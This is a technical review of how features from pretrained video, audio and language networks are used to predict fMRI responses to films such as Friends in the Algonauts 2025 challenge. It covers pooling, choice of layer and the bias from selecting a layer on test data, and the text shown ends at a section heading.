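# Predicting fMRI responses to films from deep network features, and what the accuracy shows about representation

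## What an encoding model of film watching is

An encoding model predicts measured brain activity from a description of the stimulus. In studies of film watching, the stimulus is a film or television episode, the brain activity is recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and the description is a long list of numbers for each moment of the film. In recent work, those numbers mostly come from artificial neural networks trained for some other purpose, such as recognising objects or transcribing speech. Researchers run the film through such a network, record the activations of its internal units, and use regression to find the combination of activations that best matches the fMRI recordings. If the model also predicts responses to film not used in the regression, it has captured some regular relation between the film and the brain activity, though it is harder to say what kind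 of relation.

### What the scanner records

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of neurons only indirectly. When a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, its supply of oxygenated blood rises, which changes the magnetic signal. This is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Its response to a brief event peaks roughly five seconds after the event and takes several more seconds to fade. A door that slams one minute into an episode therefore shows up most strongly in images from about 65 seconds in, overlapping with the response to whatever happened just before.

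The scanner images the brain repeatedly, and the interval between successive images is the repetition time, or TR. Courtois NeuroMod's *MRI*, the scanner documentation for the largest film dataset, gives a TR of 1.49 seconds. At 24 frames per second, about 36 frames of film pass between images. Each image is a grid of voxels, small volumes of the brain (here cubes two millimetres on a side), and each voxel yields one number per TR. A voxel is much larger than a neuron, so its number pools the activity of a great many cells.

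Some researchers fit a model to every voxel separately, which keeps the finest detail the scanner allows. Others average the voxels within a region, called a parcel, and predict the average. Averaging cancels some of the noise and reduces the number of signals to predict from tens of thousands to about a thousand, but it loses any pattern finer than the parcel.

### The equation and the score

In the standard case the model is a weighted sum. Write $x_j(t)$ for the value of feature $j$ at time $t$ of the film and $\hat{y}_v(t)$ for the predicted BOLD signal in voxel (or parcel) $v$ at that time. Then

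$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{j}\sum_{d} w_{v,j,d}\; x_j(t-d)$$

The features $x$ describe the film and are the same for every voxel. The regression estimates a separate set of weights $w$ for each voxel. The index $d$ runs over a few delays, because the signal at any moment depends on what the film showed some seconds earlier. Researchers give the regression several copies of each feature, each shifted by a different delay, and it fits a weight for each copy.

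*A Continuous Semantic Space Describes the Representation of Thousands of Object and Action Categories* (Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2012) provides a concrete example because its features are plain words. One feature has the value 1 in any second of film that contains a wolf and 0 otherwise. Three delayed copies record whether a wolf was on screen 4, 6 or 8 seconds earlier. A wolf is also a canine, a carnivore and a mammal, so those features also have the value 1, and the predicted response to the scene is the sum of all the weights that apply. One voxel in the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, had high weights for buildings, roads and vehicles and slightly negative ones for birds and body parts.

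The first difficulty is the number of weights. In Gallant Lab's *Fit a ridge model with motion energy features*, a worked example from the Berkeley group that developed much of this method, the film has 6,555 features and the model uses four delays. Each voxel therefore has 26,220 weights, which must be estimated from only 3,600 brain images, or two hours of data. A regression with more weights than images can fit its data perfectly, including the noise. Researchers therefore penalise large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise, and they judge the model only on film that they left out of the fitting.

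The usual measure on that unseen film is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the measured signal, here called the encoding score:

$$r_v = \frac{\sum_t \big(y_v(t)-\bar{y}_v\big)\big(\hat{y}_v(t)-\bar{\hat{y}}_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(y_v(t)-\bar{y}_v\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(\hat{y}_v(t)-\bar{\hat{y}}_v\big)^2}}$$

Here $y_v(t)$ is the measured signal and a bar marks an average over time. A score of 1 means that the prediction rises and falls exactly in step with the measurement, and 0 means no linear relation. The score ignores overall size and baseline, so a prediction with the right ups and downs at half the right height still gets 1. Squaring the score gives the share of the signal's variance that the prediction accounts for once rescaled, so an encoding score of 0.2 corresponds to 4 per cent. Even a good model can score this low, because much of the BOLD signal comes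 from sources that no model of the film could predict, such as scanner noise, breathing and mind wandering.

### Why films, and what they cost

A classic fMRI experiment isolates one thing, for example by showing participants faces and then houses and subtracting one response from the other. Huth and colleagues chose films instead because films contain many of the objects and actions of daily life and evoke strong responses across much of the brain. A film also runs continuously for hours, which the regression needs, and combines pictures, sound and speech. Participants in a scanner will tolerate a sitcom for far longer than flashing photographs.

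An experimenter who uses films gives up control over what occurs together. In films, people who talk usually have visible mouths, so Huth and colleagues note that a voxel might appear to respond to talking when it really responds to mouths. With enough film, the regression could tell the two apart, because sometimes a mouth is still or a speaker is off screen, but they had only two hours and conceded that some of the confusion might remain. In a worked example from the Gallant Lab, the faces in a film always appear in the same part of the picture. Features that describe only motion at each screen position, not faces, could then predict the activity of a face-responsive area.

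One partial remedy is to add the suspected confound to the model. Huth and colleagues included a measure of the total motion in each second of film, because scenes with fire or snow contain a lot of movement and early visual areas might otherwise have seemed to respond to fire and snow themselves. This works only for confounds that someone has thought of. Their broader defence of films is that testing a few chosen categories is worse. An experimenter who tests five categories has already decided which five matter, and if that choice is wrong, the mistake cannot be found in the data, whereas the correlations within a film can be measured. This is a fair argument for collecting film data, but an unmeasured confound could still undermine any particular conclusion.

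Experimenters also can't control what participants attend to while watching a film. One model predicted responses poorly in the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, and its developers suspected that shifts in the participants' attention were the cause.

### From hand-built features to pretrained networks

The early film models used features that people designed. Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues (2011), in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, described each moment of film by its motion energy, which is the output of a large bank of filters, each tuned to a pattern of a certain size and orientation moving through one part of the picture. Until then, the slowness of the BOLD signal had made moving stimuli very hard to model. They solved this by using separate model components for the fast visual information and the slow blood response.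 They also used the models in reverse, searching a large library of film clips for those that best explained a recording, and produced blurry but recognisable reconstructions of what people had watched.

Huth and colleagues modelled responses to the objects and actions in a film instead of its motion. One observer went through two hours of film second by second and tagged the salient objects and actions with terms from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. That gave 1,364 labels, and the hierarchy supplied 341 more general ones, for 1,705 in all. Five men, three of whom had co-written the study, watched the film in the scanner. On film that had not been used to fit it, the model predicted 22 per cent of cortical voxels better than chance, at a lenient threshold that about 1 per cent would pass by luck. The model's predictions were also used to identify which 18-second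 stretch of film a person had been watching. The identification was right 76 per cent of the time, against 1.9 per cent for guessing.

Deep networks made it possible to extract features from a film without a human observer. In *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features for Rapid Categorization*, Wen and colleagues (2018) passed the film through ResNet, a network for recognising objects in images, and used the activations of its layers as features. They still fitted a separate linear regression for each voxel. The average encoding scores across the visual cortex in three participants were 0.43, 0.36 and 0.37. The researchers kept ResNet's own weights frozen, so they fitted only the regression weights to brain data.

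The features can also be learned from brain data, along with the final weights. *End-to-end neural system identification with neural information flow* (2021) trained a network directly on fMRI responses to video. The network predicted responses in most voxels of every visual region examined, and did particularly well in area MT, which is sensitive to motion. But this kind of training requires a great deal of scanning, and frozen networks remain the common choice.

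All four of these studies concerned what people see. Adding what they hear and understand needed a different kind of dataset.

### The Courtois NeuroMod films and the Algonauts 2025 challenge

The Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling, or Courtois NeuroMod, scanned six people over several years. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) reports about 200 hours of fMRI for each participant. They watched films, played video games, memorised pictures and listened to stories, wearing custom-milled foam head cases to keep still. Anyone can access the data from four of the six without restriction.

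The film part became a public benchmark in January 2025, when *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to predict the responses of four participants. The organisers supplied the film frames, the soundtrack, a time-stamped transcript and the BOLD signal in 1,000 parcels for every TR, but withheld the fMRI recordings for two sets of test film.

| Film | Hours per participant | Use |
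|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, seasons 1 to 6 | 55 | Fitting |
| *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the nature documentary *Life* | 10 | Fitting |
| *Friends*, season 7 | 10 | Testing on familiar material |
| Six further films | 2 | Testing on unfamiliar material |

The 65 hours of fitting data contain about 157,000 brain images per person, more than thirty times what Huth and colleagues had. Researchers usually set some of this data aside while they tune a model. *MultiFlow* (Bui, Vo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used seasons 1 to 5 and the four films for fitting and kept season 6 for validation.

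Courtois NeuroMod's *Datasets* records that each participant saw *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice, which is why these two account for more than half of the ten hours of films. The repeats let researchers estimate how much of the signal is consistent from one viewing to the next. The same page lists participants 1 and 2 as native French speakers and participants 3 and 5 as bilingual from childhood. These are the four people in the challenge, so half the data on how brains respond to English dialogue come from people who learned English as a second language, though all four are fluent. With only four participants, researchers can test whether a model carries over from one film to another in the same person, but they can learn much less about people in general.

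The heavy share of *Friends* is the most consequential feature of the data. Over 55 hours, the same six actors talk in the same few rooms, and a laugh track follows the jokes. Particular faces, voices and sets therefore occur together far more reliably than they do elsewhere, and a model can score well by relying on these pairings. Testing on season 7 would not expose this reliance, because the pairings still hold there. For this reason, the test also includes six out-of-distribution films, which differ in kind from the film used for fitting. The organisers did not reveal what they were until the final week. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) mentions that one was a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

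To rank the entries, Gifford and colleagues computed the encoding score for every parcel and participant and averaged the scores into one number. For the six films, they scored each film separately before averaging. Their baseline, a linear model with visual, sound and language features, reached 0.20 on season 7 and 0.09 on the six films. They chose the winner on the six films alone, where the winning entry reached 0.21. Comparing these scores with the 0.43 that Wen and colleagues reported would be unfair, because theirs was an average over visual cortex for a purely visual model, while the Algonauts scores cover the entire cortex, including regions that may respond little to films.

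### From a score to a claim about the brain

People build these models to learn about the brain, and they usually draw conclusions directly from prediction accuracy. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* treats each set of features as a hypothesis about the information in a brain area. If the features significantly predict an area's activity, one may conclude that the activity contains some of the same information. When two feature sets are compared, the one that predicts better is considered the better hypothesis.

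This reasoning is at least easy to follow with Huth's labels, because a person chose every feature and knows what "wolf" stands for. Bui and colleagues instead describe each TR of film with 31,872 numbers from ten frozen networks, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. When a regression finds a mixture of those numbers that tracks a parcel's response, the mixture might reflect something the parcel computes, or something that merely occurs alongside it in *Friends*. Gifford and colleagues, who built a competition on predictive accuracy, say that better prediction does not by itself bring a better explanation, though they expect it to help by ruling out theories that predict badly and by suggesting new ones. It remains an open question whether a network that predicts the brain's responses to film well also represents what the brain represents.

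## Turning film into features: video, sound, speech and dialogue

A frozen network accepts only certain inputs, such as a fixed number of frames, a stretch of audio or a string of words. Before fitting a regression, researchers therefore cut the film into suitable pieces, run each piece through a network, and reduce the activations to one list of numbers per moment. The last step deserves the most scrutiny because the regression cannot recover information lost there.

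d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe how their team at Meta built the model that won the Algonauts 2025 challenge. The recipe computes features at two points per second for every modality, so that picture, sound and words line up in time. Suppose that ten minutes into a recording of *Friends*, between 10:00 and 10:01, a character finishes a joke and the laugh track starts. For that second, the recipe yields two lists of numbers each for video, sound and text.

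Most of the computing happens at this stage. Extracting the features took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, but training a model on the stored features took 24 hours on one. Because the networks stay frozen, the team only had to run them over the films once.

### Video

TRIBE gets its video features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on unlabelled video to predict an internal description of parts that were hidden from it. To describe the film at 10:01, the network receives 64 frames spread over the four seconds from 9:57. The next window starts half a second later, so the two overlap by three and a half seconds.

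Inside the network, the frames become tokens, small blocks of video that the network processes together. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Pairing the frames leaves 32 time steps, and a grid of 16 by 16 patches divides each picture into 256 positions, which makes 8,192 tokens. Each of the 40 layers represents every token by 1,408 numbers, so a single layer produces about 11.5 million numbers for one point on the half-second grid. For 65 hours of film, that would come to more than five trillion numbers per layer. TRIBE instead averages over all the tokens:

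$$x_j(t) = \frac{1}{32 \cdot 256}\sum_{\tau=1}^{32}\sum_{p=1}^{256} a_j(\tau,p)$$

Here $a_j(\tau,p)$ is the activation of unit $j$ for patch $p$ at time step $\tau$, and $x_j(t)$ is one of the features in the regression. The equation reduces the 11.5 million activations to 1,408 features, or 1,280 by d'Ascoli and colleagues' count.

This kind of averaging, called pooling, removes most of the information about where things are. A face gives similar averages whether it is on the left or right of the screen, although some information about position may remain because an activation can itself depend on location. The average also merges the time steps, so it retains little about whether a door closed at the start or end of the four seconds.

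Losing position is more serious than losing timing. The BOLD signal smears events over several seconds, so the scanner could hardly have registered the exact moment of the door. But early visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field, and fMRI can resolve those maps. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the features to keep the data manageable, and they expected this to worsen predictions in these areas. A year later the team used the same method and repeated the warning for its successor, TRIBE v2, which was trained on several fMRI datasets at once. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. A later section covers the use of controlled stimuli to test whether the maps are missing from its predictions.

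There is some direct evidence that pooling hurts prediction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, modelled the responses of 66 people aged 5 to 22 to two animated clips. Their visual features came from the first stage of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which has 64 channels on a grid of 27 by 27 positions. They first averaged each channel over the grid, and the resulting 64 numbers explained little variance in visual regions. When they instead kept all 46,656 values per frame and compressed them to 128 with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of values that vary most, the contribution of the visual features rose substantially. The comparison slightly favours the second version, which also had twice as many features. AlexNet's first stage also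 responds mainly to edges and local contrast, which are informative mostly because of their position. Averaging a deep layer, where the activations carry more information about content, probably loses less.

Other entrants used shorter clips. In *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs*, Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025) at the Medical AI Research Center (MedARC) took 15 frames from the 1.49 seconds of each TR, ran them through V-JEPA 2 and averaged the patches. The third-placed team, Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025), ran clips of the same length through four visual networks, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, in *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*. The three entries scored within about 0.006 of one another on the six out-of-distribution films. This shows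 that several quite different ways of extracting video features can work, but not that the choice is unimportant, because the entries also differed in much else.

### Sound and speech

TRIBE cuts the soundtrack into 60-second chunks and passes each one through Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. The network produces 50 sets of activations per second, which TRIBE resamples to two. This blurs together the speech sounds within each half second, so the features for a word like "cat" keep little of the order of its consonants. The BOLD signal would have blurred these sounds anyway, as with the door.

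The chunking also lets later sound into the features, because Wav2Vec-BERT works in both directions and each activation can reflect sound from anywhere in its chunk. If the chunks run from the start of the recording, a new one begins at 10:00. The features for the joke can then carry information about the laughter that follows it, and even about the next scene, but nothing about the conversation that set the joke up. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that their audio features contain the future of the stimulus, while their text and video features contain only the past. A viewer may anticipate what comes next but has heard only what came before. This access to later sound does no harm if the goal is to win a competition, but it should be removed if the features are to serve as a hypothesis about hearing.

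MedARC used Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. Whisper's encoder turns sound into activations, and its decoder turns those activations into text. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues kept only the encoder. They passed in the audio of one TR at a time and averaged the output over that TR, so the features cover about a second and a half of sound, which is long enough for a few words but too short for most sentences. Eren and colleagues used windows of the same length with two speech networks and CLAP, an audio network that learned to link sounds with written descriptions.

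Whisper was built to recognise speech, but Torrico Villanueva and colleagues describe its encoder as representing general acoustics as well, which makes sense for a network that has to transcribe people talking over music and traffic. When the laugh track comes in at 10:01, Whisper's activations change, and so does the response of any parcel in auditory cortex that responds to loud sounds in general. The regression will link the two, and the resulting score shows that the activations contain something the parcel responds to, but not that it is speech. To show that it is speech, researchers need to add plain acoustic features, such as loudness, to the model and check what Whisper still explains, much as Huth and colleagues added total motion to theirs.

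### Dialogue

To compute the text features, TRIBE takes each word in the time-stamped transcript along with the 1,024 words before it, several minutes of dialogue, and runs them through Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters. It keeps only the activations for the word itself, a list of 2,048 numbers. Llama processes text from left to right, so these activations depend on the word and what came before it. For example, "fine" at the end of a quarrel gets different features from "fine" in a remark about the weather.

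TRIBE fits the words to the half-second grid by adding up the lists of numbers for all words that overlap each half-second. Three quick words therefore produce larger values than one slow word, and silence produces zeros, so the text features also reflect when people talk and how fast. For this reason alone, a language model's features could predict fairly well a parcel that responds to any human voice, regardless of what is said. MedARC ran each transcript through Llama in one go and averaged over the words in each TR, which removes the effect of the word count.

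Eren and colleagues used two older language models, BERT for the most recent words and Longformer for longer stretches. They also put the previous episode's transcript before the current one to give its opening lines some context.

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and a silent film has no dialogue to transcribe. For the silent Charlie Chaplin film in the test set, MedARC first gave Llama a dummy transcript that contained only time stamps. The team later submitted predictions from a model without Llama features. The score rose from 0.221 to 0.239 for participant 1 and from 0.128 to 0.141 for participant 5, but fell slightly for the other two. The team had also dropped the nature documentary *Life* from that model's fitting data, so removing the text features may not fully explain the changes.

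### Networks that take several inputs at once

In the recipes so far, each network handles one kind of input, and dialogue, images and sound are combined only in the model fitted to the brain data. MedARC also extracted features from two multimodal language models, InternVL3, which takes images and text, and Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes images, text and sound. For each TR, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues fed the preceding 20 seconds of film through the network in a single pass and averaged the activations over only the tokens from the current TR.

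InternVL3 receives the first frame of each TR and the words spoken during that TR, so 20 seconds of film become about thirteen stills with captions. A shrug that starts and ends between two stills is missing from the input. Qwen2.5-Omni receives two frames per segment and the audio, so its features can reflect a laugh track.

The averaging also mixes picture tokens with word tokens. If the averaged features predict a parcel's response, we can't tell from the score whether the prediction depends on the picture or the dialogue. Finding out would require running the network again without one of the inputs.

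### How well each network does alone

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues fitted the same small model separately to each network's features, using the first five seasons of *Friends*, *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The encoding scores on film outside that set were as follows.

| Network | Input | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | frames, sound, transcript | 0.276 | 0.228 | 0.168 |
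| InternVL3 | frames, transcript | 0.245 | 0.188 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.2 | transcript | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2 | frames | 0.229 | 0.177 | 0.101 |
| Whisper | sound | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.091 |

The *Hidden Figures* column is slightly less independent than the others, because the team used that film to decide when to stop training.

Llama and V-JEPA 2 score almost the same, which is striking because Llama received no pictures and V-JEPA 2 received no words. They may still predict different things, since the score is an average over 1,000 parcels and two networks can reach the same average by doing well in different parts of the cortex. The averaging probably also lowers Whisper's score, because Whisper helps mostly in and around auditory cortex.

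In TRIBE, by contrast, sound came out ahead of dialogue. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained their model on one modality at a time, video reached 0.25, audio 0.24 and text 0.22. The two comparisons differ in several ways, including the held-out recordings and the model that predicts brain responses from the features. One likely cause of the different order is that TRIBE extracted its sound features from 60-second chunks of audio rather than from a second and a half. Whisper's last place in the MedARC ranking is therefore weak evidence that the soundtrack matters less to the brain than the dialogue.

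The gap at the top of the table is also only weak evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni benefits from the sound that InternVL3 lacks. When the MedARC team was choosing layers, the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 reached at most 0.243 on season 6, close to the figure in the table. The 8-billion version reached 0.275 without any sound, matching the best Qwen score in the same comparison. The larger Qwen didn't do better either, scoring 0.270 with 7 billion parameters against 0.275 with 3 billion. Differences of a few hundredths between networks may therefore reflect which release a team chose.

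### Image networks against video networks

A video network needs far more computation than an image network, so it is useful to know what the extra computation adds. In *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*, Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025) compared 99 networks on fMRI responses to short clips. They used the BOLD Moments dataset, described in *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*, for which ten people watched more than a thousand three-second clips. Their comparison used the 102 clips that every participant had watched ten times.

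They didn't fit a regression. For every pair of clips $i$ and $j$, they computed how different the two responses were, once from the voxels in a brain region and once from the activations $f$ in a network layer:

$$M_{ij} = 1 - r(f_i, f_j)$$

The 102 clips form 5,151 pairs. One list records how differently the brain region responds to the two clips in each pair, and a second list does the same for the layer. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is high if clips that evoke similar activity in the region also evoke similar activations in the layer. Sartzetaki and colleagues chose this technique, called representational similarity analysis, because regression can reweight a network's features until they fit the brain responses, which tends to hide differences between networks. Their scores are therefore not encoding scores and can't be compared with the ones above.

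Most image networks are trained to name objects and most video networks to name actions, so comparing the two types directly would mix the effect of using information over time with the effect of the training task. To separate these effects, the study included ten networks that were trained to name actions but processed each frame separately and combined the results only by averaging.

In early visual cortex, networks that combine information across frames scored clearly higher than image networks, and training on actions did not help. In later visual regions, the training task mattered more. Image networks trained on actions generally did better than those trained on objects, and video networks were not much better than the action-trained image networks. Four networks scored lower in two face-selective regions when trained on videos that never show faces than when trained on Kinetics-400,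 a large set of action videos. A network's features thus depend on what its training videos contained, so a poor score in a face region may be due to the training set.

For a film study, this is a reason to use a video network, at least for early visual cortex. But the clips lasted three seconds, so they can't show whether a network tracks anything longer. Nearly all the networks were trained with labels, and Sartzetaki and colleagues did not have the matched networks needed to compare that with label-free training like V-JEPA 2's. They also kept each layer's spatial layout before compressing it, and the advantage in early visual cortex might shrink with a recipe like TRIBE's, which averages the layout away. Earlier work by Garcia and colleagues, however, which used regression and videos of social actions, found the advantage of video networks mainly in the motion area MT and a body-selective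 region.

A more basic comparison is between network features and raw pixels. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, fitted models to some viewers and tested them on others who had watched the same four films. V-JEPA 2 features raised the correlation over pixels by 35 per cent with a linear model, and by 13 per cent with the TRIBE v2 architecture, which can do more processing of its own. Features from CLIP and DINOv2, both image networks, gave a similar overall pattern. The feature sets differed in size, so Zhao and colleagues don't credit the whole gain to pretraining. The test also used the same films as the fitting, so it gives little evidence about prediction for new films.

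### Ratings as features

Some researchers use features whose meaning is known in advance, like Huth's labels or ratings of how pleasant a scene is at each moment. Multimodal language models can now supply such ratings in place of people.

*Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of three short animated films by people and by language models. Young adults watched the films and rated them with a joystick on a scale from −10 to 10. One group of 34 rated how strongly they perceived the characters' thoughts, feelings and intentions (theory of mind). Another group of 42 rated valence, how positive or negative the film felt. Three language models rated the same qualities from single frames, without sound or earlier frames.

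Averaged over models and films, the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.43 for valence and 0.27 for theory of mind. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the time shift that made each correlation largest. The higher correlation for valence fits the models' task, since a smile is visible in a single frame but a plan or a false belief usually isn't. The models agreed with one another more than with people.

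Both model and human ratings could predict fMRI responses, though not consistently. In *The Present*, a film of about three minutes, the model ratings predicted more brain regions above chance than the human ratings did. For valence in *Partly Cloudy*, the human ratings predicted more regions than any single model's. The researchers warn against ranking the raters by these counts, because they tested each source only against chance, not against the others. They also note that either kind of rating may vary with simpler features, such as whether a character is on screen or how much movement there is. A "theory of mind" rating may therefore predict responses in a visual area partly because it tracks whether characters are on screen.

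In their study of the 66 young viewers, Huang and colleagues fitted the AlexNet features together with two other feature sets. One contained six social measures: human and model ratings of valence and theory of mind, the number of people on screen, and whether a face was visible. For the other, a language model described the scene in each sampled frame, and a second network converted the descriptions into numbers. The AlexNet features gave the strongest and most widespread predictions. The descriptions contributed mainly in visual areas and in regions that direct attention. The social measures did not contribute significantly in any region.

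That result is weaker evidence against social features than it may appear. The number of people and the presence of a face correlated strongly with both the AlexNet features and the descriptions, so those sets could account for much of what the social measures would otherwise have predicted. The regression also included only six social features, alongside 128 visual and 64 descriptive ones, with only 13 minutes of film per person. Although anyone can read the descriptions, the regression receives only the 64 numbers derived from them, which are about as hard to interpret as a layer of V-JEPA 2.

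## Choosing the layer

A deep network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces its own set of activations. V-JEPA 2 has 40 layers, so running a film through it gives 40 sets of activations for each moment, and any of these sets could serve as the features.

Each layer of a deep network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so depth adds no information about the film. It changes which information a weighted sum of activations can extract. The pixels of a frame determine whether it shows a face, but no weighted sum of pixel values is high for faces and low for everything else. In a deep layer, some weighted sum often comes close. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as "linearly readable information", and by that definition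 every layer represents something different. An encoding model usually predicts the fMRI response with a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so the choice of layer can change its score a good deal, and the last layer is not necessarily the best choice.

### Four ways to use the layers

The simplest approach is to pick one layer per network and use it for the whole brain. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues at MedARC fitted a separate model to each of several candidate layers and kept the layer that predicted best. Every parcel then gets the same features, so a layer that predicts auditory cortex poorly can still be chosen if it predicts enough other parcels well.

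Researchers can instead pick the best layer for each voxel or parcel. This takes many more comparisons, but it produces a map of which layer best predicts responses in each part of the cortex.

Joining the features from all the layers into one long list avoids having to choose one layer. For V-JEPA 2, the list would have 56,320 features per moment. With four delays, the regression would have more than 225,000 weights per voxel to fit from about 157,000 brain images per person. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), which used EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from people looking at pictures, joined the layers and compressed them to at most 3,000 components before the regression.

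In TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues split each network's layers into a few groups, average the activations within each group and join the averages end to end. A linear layer, trained on the brain data with the rest of the model, then turns the result into 1,024 numbers per modality. Training can therefore weight the groups differently, but the layers within a group count equally.

The stated aim was to keep both low-level and high-level information, but the default settings mark the groups at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of a network's depth. If these figures are boundaries, the groups leave out the first half of every network. The team's winning entry combined 1,000 models trained with varying settings. Some used groups that covered the full depth, and some used single layers instead of averages. The entry weighted each model separately for each parcel, according to the model's score on validation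 recordings.

### What MedARC's comparison found

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues published scores for every layer they tried. They used the same fitting and test films as in their comparison of whole networks. The table gives the scores for three of the networks.

| Network | Layer | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 5 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.045 |
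| | 15 | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.056 |
| | 25 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.096 |
| | 35 | 0.233 | 0.183 | 0.109 |
| | final normalisation | 0.227 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 7 | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.123 |
| | 11 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| | 15 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.122 |
| | 19 | 0.226 | 0.171 | 0.120 |
| | 23 | 0.220 | 0.166 | 0.114 |
| Whisper | 12 | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| | 25 | 0.173 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
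| | 31 | 0.163 | 0.106 | 0.090 |
| | final normalisation | 0.174 | 0.112 | 0.094 |

V-JEPA 2's score on *Friends* rises by about a third between layers 5 and 35, and its score on the nature documentary *Life* more than doubles. Shallow layers therefore generalize especially poorly to an unfamiliar kind of film. Some of the increase probably comes from MedARC's averaging over the picture, which hurts shallow layers more than deep ones.

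Llama's scores on *Friends* differ by less than 0.01 between its best and worst layers. Whisper's scores fall with depth on *Friends* but show no clear trend on the other two films. The normalisation after Whisper's last layer only rescales the activations, yet it raises the score on *Friends* from 0.163 to 0.174. A gap of 0.01 between two layers may therefore reflect the scale of the activations more than their content.

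Two of the 25 fMRI studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) found roughly the reverse of MedARC's results. In one, on people listening to podcasts, Whisper's scores rose steadily with depth, and in the other, the scores of video networks fell from early to deep layers. The Whisper results may differ because MedARC gave it only a second and a half of sound at a time, which leaves its deeper layers little to combine. The ranking of layers depends on the clip length, the pooling and the film as well as on the network, so copying a "best layer" from another study is risky.

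MedARC also tried only a few layers per network. Prediction accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni was still rising at layer 20, the deepest tested, so their best layers may be deeper.

### Keeping the choice away from the test film

V-JEPA 2 predicts responses to *Life* with a score of 0.109 if the layer is chosen on *Friends* (layer 35) and 0.118 if it is chosen on *Life* (the final normalisation). The second score is about 8 per cent higher, but choosing the layer that way requires brain responses to the film being predicted, which a researcher would not have for a new film.

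Chance adds a further inflation, even if all layers are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, because the test film is finite and the recordings are noisy. The highest of several scores tends to be one whose error happened to be positive. If $L$ layers share a true score $r$ and their errors are independent, with a normal distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected maximum is

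$$E\left[\max_{l}\hat{r}_l\right] = r + c_L\,\sigma$$

where $c_L$ is about 1.2 for 5 layers and 2.2 for 40. Take a voxel that doesn't respond to the film at all, and a test film worth 400 independent brain images, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.05. The best of 40 layers would then score about 0.11 on average, though the true value is zero. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so their errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller than this. It is also smaller for an average over 1,000 parcels, whose errors partly cancel. Maps that pick a best layer for each voxel have it worst.

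*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026), an fMRI study of people playing games, chose each model's layer using the same held-out scores that it reported, and warns that the peaks are therefore "slightly optimistic". *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) chose each voxel's best layer only from layers that passed a stricter significance test than it used elsewhere. This reduces the number of voxels that get a layer by luck, but the winning layer's score can still be optimistic because it was picked for being the highest.

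The clean solution is to choose the layer on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) fixed the peak layer on validation data before examining any test results, and required the peak to beat the second-best layer by at least 0.002. Its scores don't measure film responses, so the threshold doesn't transfer exactly, but Llama's best layer on *Friends* leads the next by only 0.001.

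MedARC chose its layers using the same films on which it later compared the networks, so those comparisons slightly overstate the networks' accuracy. The competition result doesn't have this bias, because the organisers withheld the fMRI recordings used for scoring. The choice of validation films still affected the competition score. The combined prediction scored 0.204 on the six out-of-distribution films when the team picked its best models for each parcel using *Life* alone, and 0.209 when it used both *Life* and *The Bourne Supremacy*.

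### Do early layers match sensory cortex?

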